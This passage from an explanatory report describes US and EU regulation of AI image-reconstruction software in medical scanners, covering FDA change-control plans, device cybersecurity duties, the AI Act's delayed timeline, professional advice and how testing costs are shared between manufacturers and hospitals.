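The rules for planned updates are further along, since the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to an AI model, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. Other changes may still need one. Hospitals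 therefore have a reason to repeat their own tests after an update, since a retrained network could arrive without a fresh FDA review.

The FDA is also considering rules for devices that use generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Diffusion models are technically generative, but whether future advice covers their use in reconstruction will depend on how the FDA defines generative AI.

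Congress has made some cybersecurity safeguards compulsory. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must give the FDA a component list and a plan for dealing with flaws discovered after sale, according to *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance* by the security company Blue Goat Cyber. They must also supply security updates. The law took effect in 2023 and does not apply to an older scanner until its manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review.

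The agency explains how to meet these duties in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced an earlier version on 3 February. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out that the guidance is not binding, although a company that ignores it may find it harder to get a product cleared. The duties apply to manufacturers, so they do not require a hospital to install an update or turn on encryption.

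### Rules in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation already applies to reconstruction software. MRI and CT scanners need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks a manufacturer's evidence. Software that controls a scanner normally falls into the same risk class. The regulation requires up-to-date information security, and manufacturers must state what security measures a hospital's network needs. They must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if a patient has died.

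The AI Act will add requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs a notified body's approval. The Act's original text counts a part whose failure endangers health as a safety component, and a reconstruction network could well be such a part. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight. They must also be protected, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors, two of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated.

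None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement says that members approved a set of simplifications in June. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to National Law Review, moved the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes substantially, and that the regulation does not define "substantial". A hospital could therefore keep using a network from 2026 for years without the new protections.

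The device rules may change too. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* describes the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to loosen the classification of some devices and end fixed five-year recertification. Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of it.

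TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, objected on the same day. It warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members work as notified bodies, so they have a financial interest in keeping the checks. The concern is still relevant to reconstruction software because users have trouble finding its errors themselves. Despite the committee's vote, the current regulation stays in force until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

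Cuocolo told the radiology congress that Europe's Cyber Resilience Act should make component lists compulsory in 2027. The act exempts products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, so it will not apply to most reconstruction software, but it may apply to other programs on a hospital's network.

### Professional advice and the evidence behind it

ECRI, an American non-profit that evaluates medical technology, ranked AI reconstruction seventh among its top ten health technology hazards for 2022. It warned that the software could distort images and affect diagnoses. This is one of the few warnings from a safety organisation specifically about reconstruction.

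Radiology societies have written more about AI that interprets images than about AI that reconstructs or enhances them. In 2024 the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America, and societies from Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand advised hospitals to monitor AI tools after installing them, but that advice covers AI tools in general.

Medical physicists test scanners with phantoms, and the American College of Radiology requires this testing every year for MRI accreditation. Phantom tests can reveal distortion or a loss of sharpness, but they don't show how a network will depict torn cartilage or a small tumour.

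In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a radiology company, describes a way to monitor AI. A language model compares each radiologist's report with the output of a diagnostic program, and radiologists then check a sample of both the agreements and the disagreements. This would not be an independent check on reconstruction, because the report and the program's output both depend on the reconstructed image. A hospital could instead compare reports with surgical or biopsy results, but this would leave out patients who had neither.

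The table shows the status of the main safeguards in December 2026.

| Safeguard | Status | Evidence for AI reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Component list and plan for security flaws | US law for newer connected devices | Helps find known flaws, but not hallucinations |
| Reports of serious incidents by manufacturers | Law in the US and EU | Few errors are likely to reach regulators |
| Protection against poisoned data and hostile inputs | EU law for high-risk devices from August 2028 | Laboratory tests of some defences |
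| Local tests and retesting after updates | Advice from researchers | Can find common faults, but not rare ones |
| Separate or unenhanced images for comparison | Advice from researchers | Exposed false findings in several small studies |
| Digital signatures on images | Optional in DICOM | The method is well proven, but hospitals seldom used it in 2019 |
| Labels on AI images | Mostly optional | No test of whether they help readers find errors |
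| Review by a second AI | Proposal | Not tested as a hospital safeguard |

Comparison images have the best direct evidence that they catch a network's own errors, but the device rules do not specifically require hospitals to keep them.

### Who should pay

Those who benefit from fast scans do not always have to check them. Hospitals gain scanner time and manufacturers sell software, while radiologists have more images to compare. If nobody compares them, patients bear any resulting harm.

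Researchers disagree about who has the main duty. Karaś and colleagues leave the testing to each hospital. Bosbach and colleagues ask more of the industry, which they say will have to show that it can improve images while collecting less data. Hospitals cannot easily examine a network when the manufacturer publishes little about it, and small hospitals may have no physicist free to examine it.

Manufacturers and hospitals can divide the technical tasks. A manufacturer can test a new version once on thousands of stored scans, which is much cheaper than having hundreds of hospitals repeat the test. It can also supply signed updates, a conventional version of each image series and a tool for exporting raw data. Only the hospital can check its own scan settings, control access to its archive and decide which patients need a slower scan.

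This division leaves a gap when a hospital combines products from several companies. Granstedt and colleagues warn that models that are each low-risk may be high-risk together, because an error in one passes into the next. The scanner's manufacturer may not know which enhancement server the hospital has bought, and the server's supplier may never have tested its product with that scanner's latest reconstruction network. Unless the purchase contracts provide otherwise, only the hospital can test the whole chain.

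Liability law may move some of the cost back to manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. It can make a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a faulty update or a missing security update. In difficult technical cases, courts can presume that a product was defective if the patient shows this is likely. The patient would still need some evidence that the image was wrong, and that evidence may no longer exist if the hospital has deleted the raw data.
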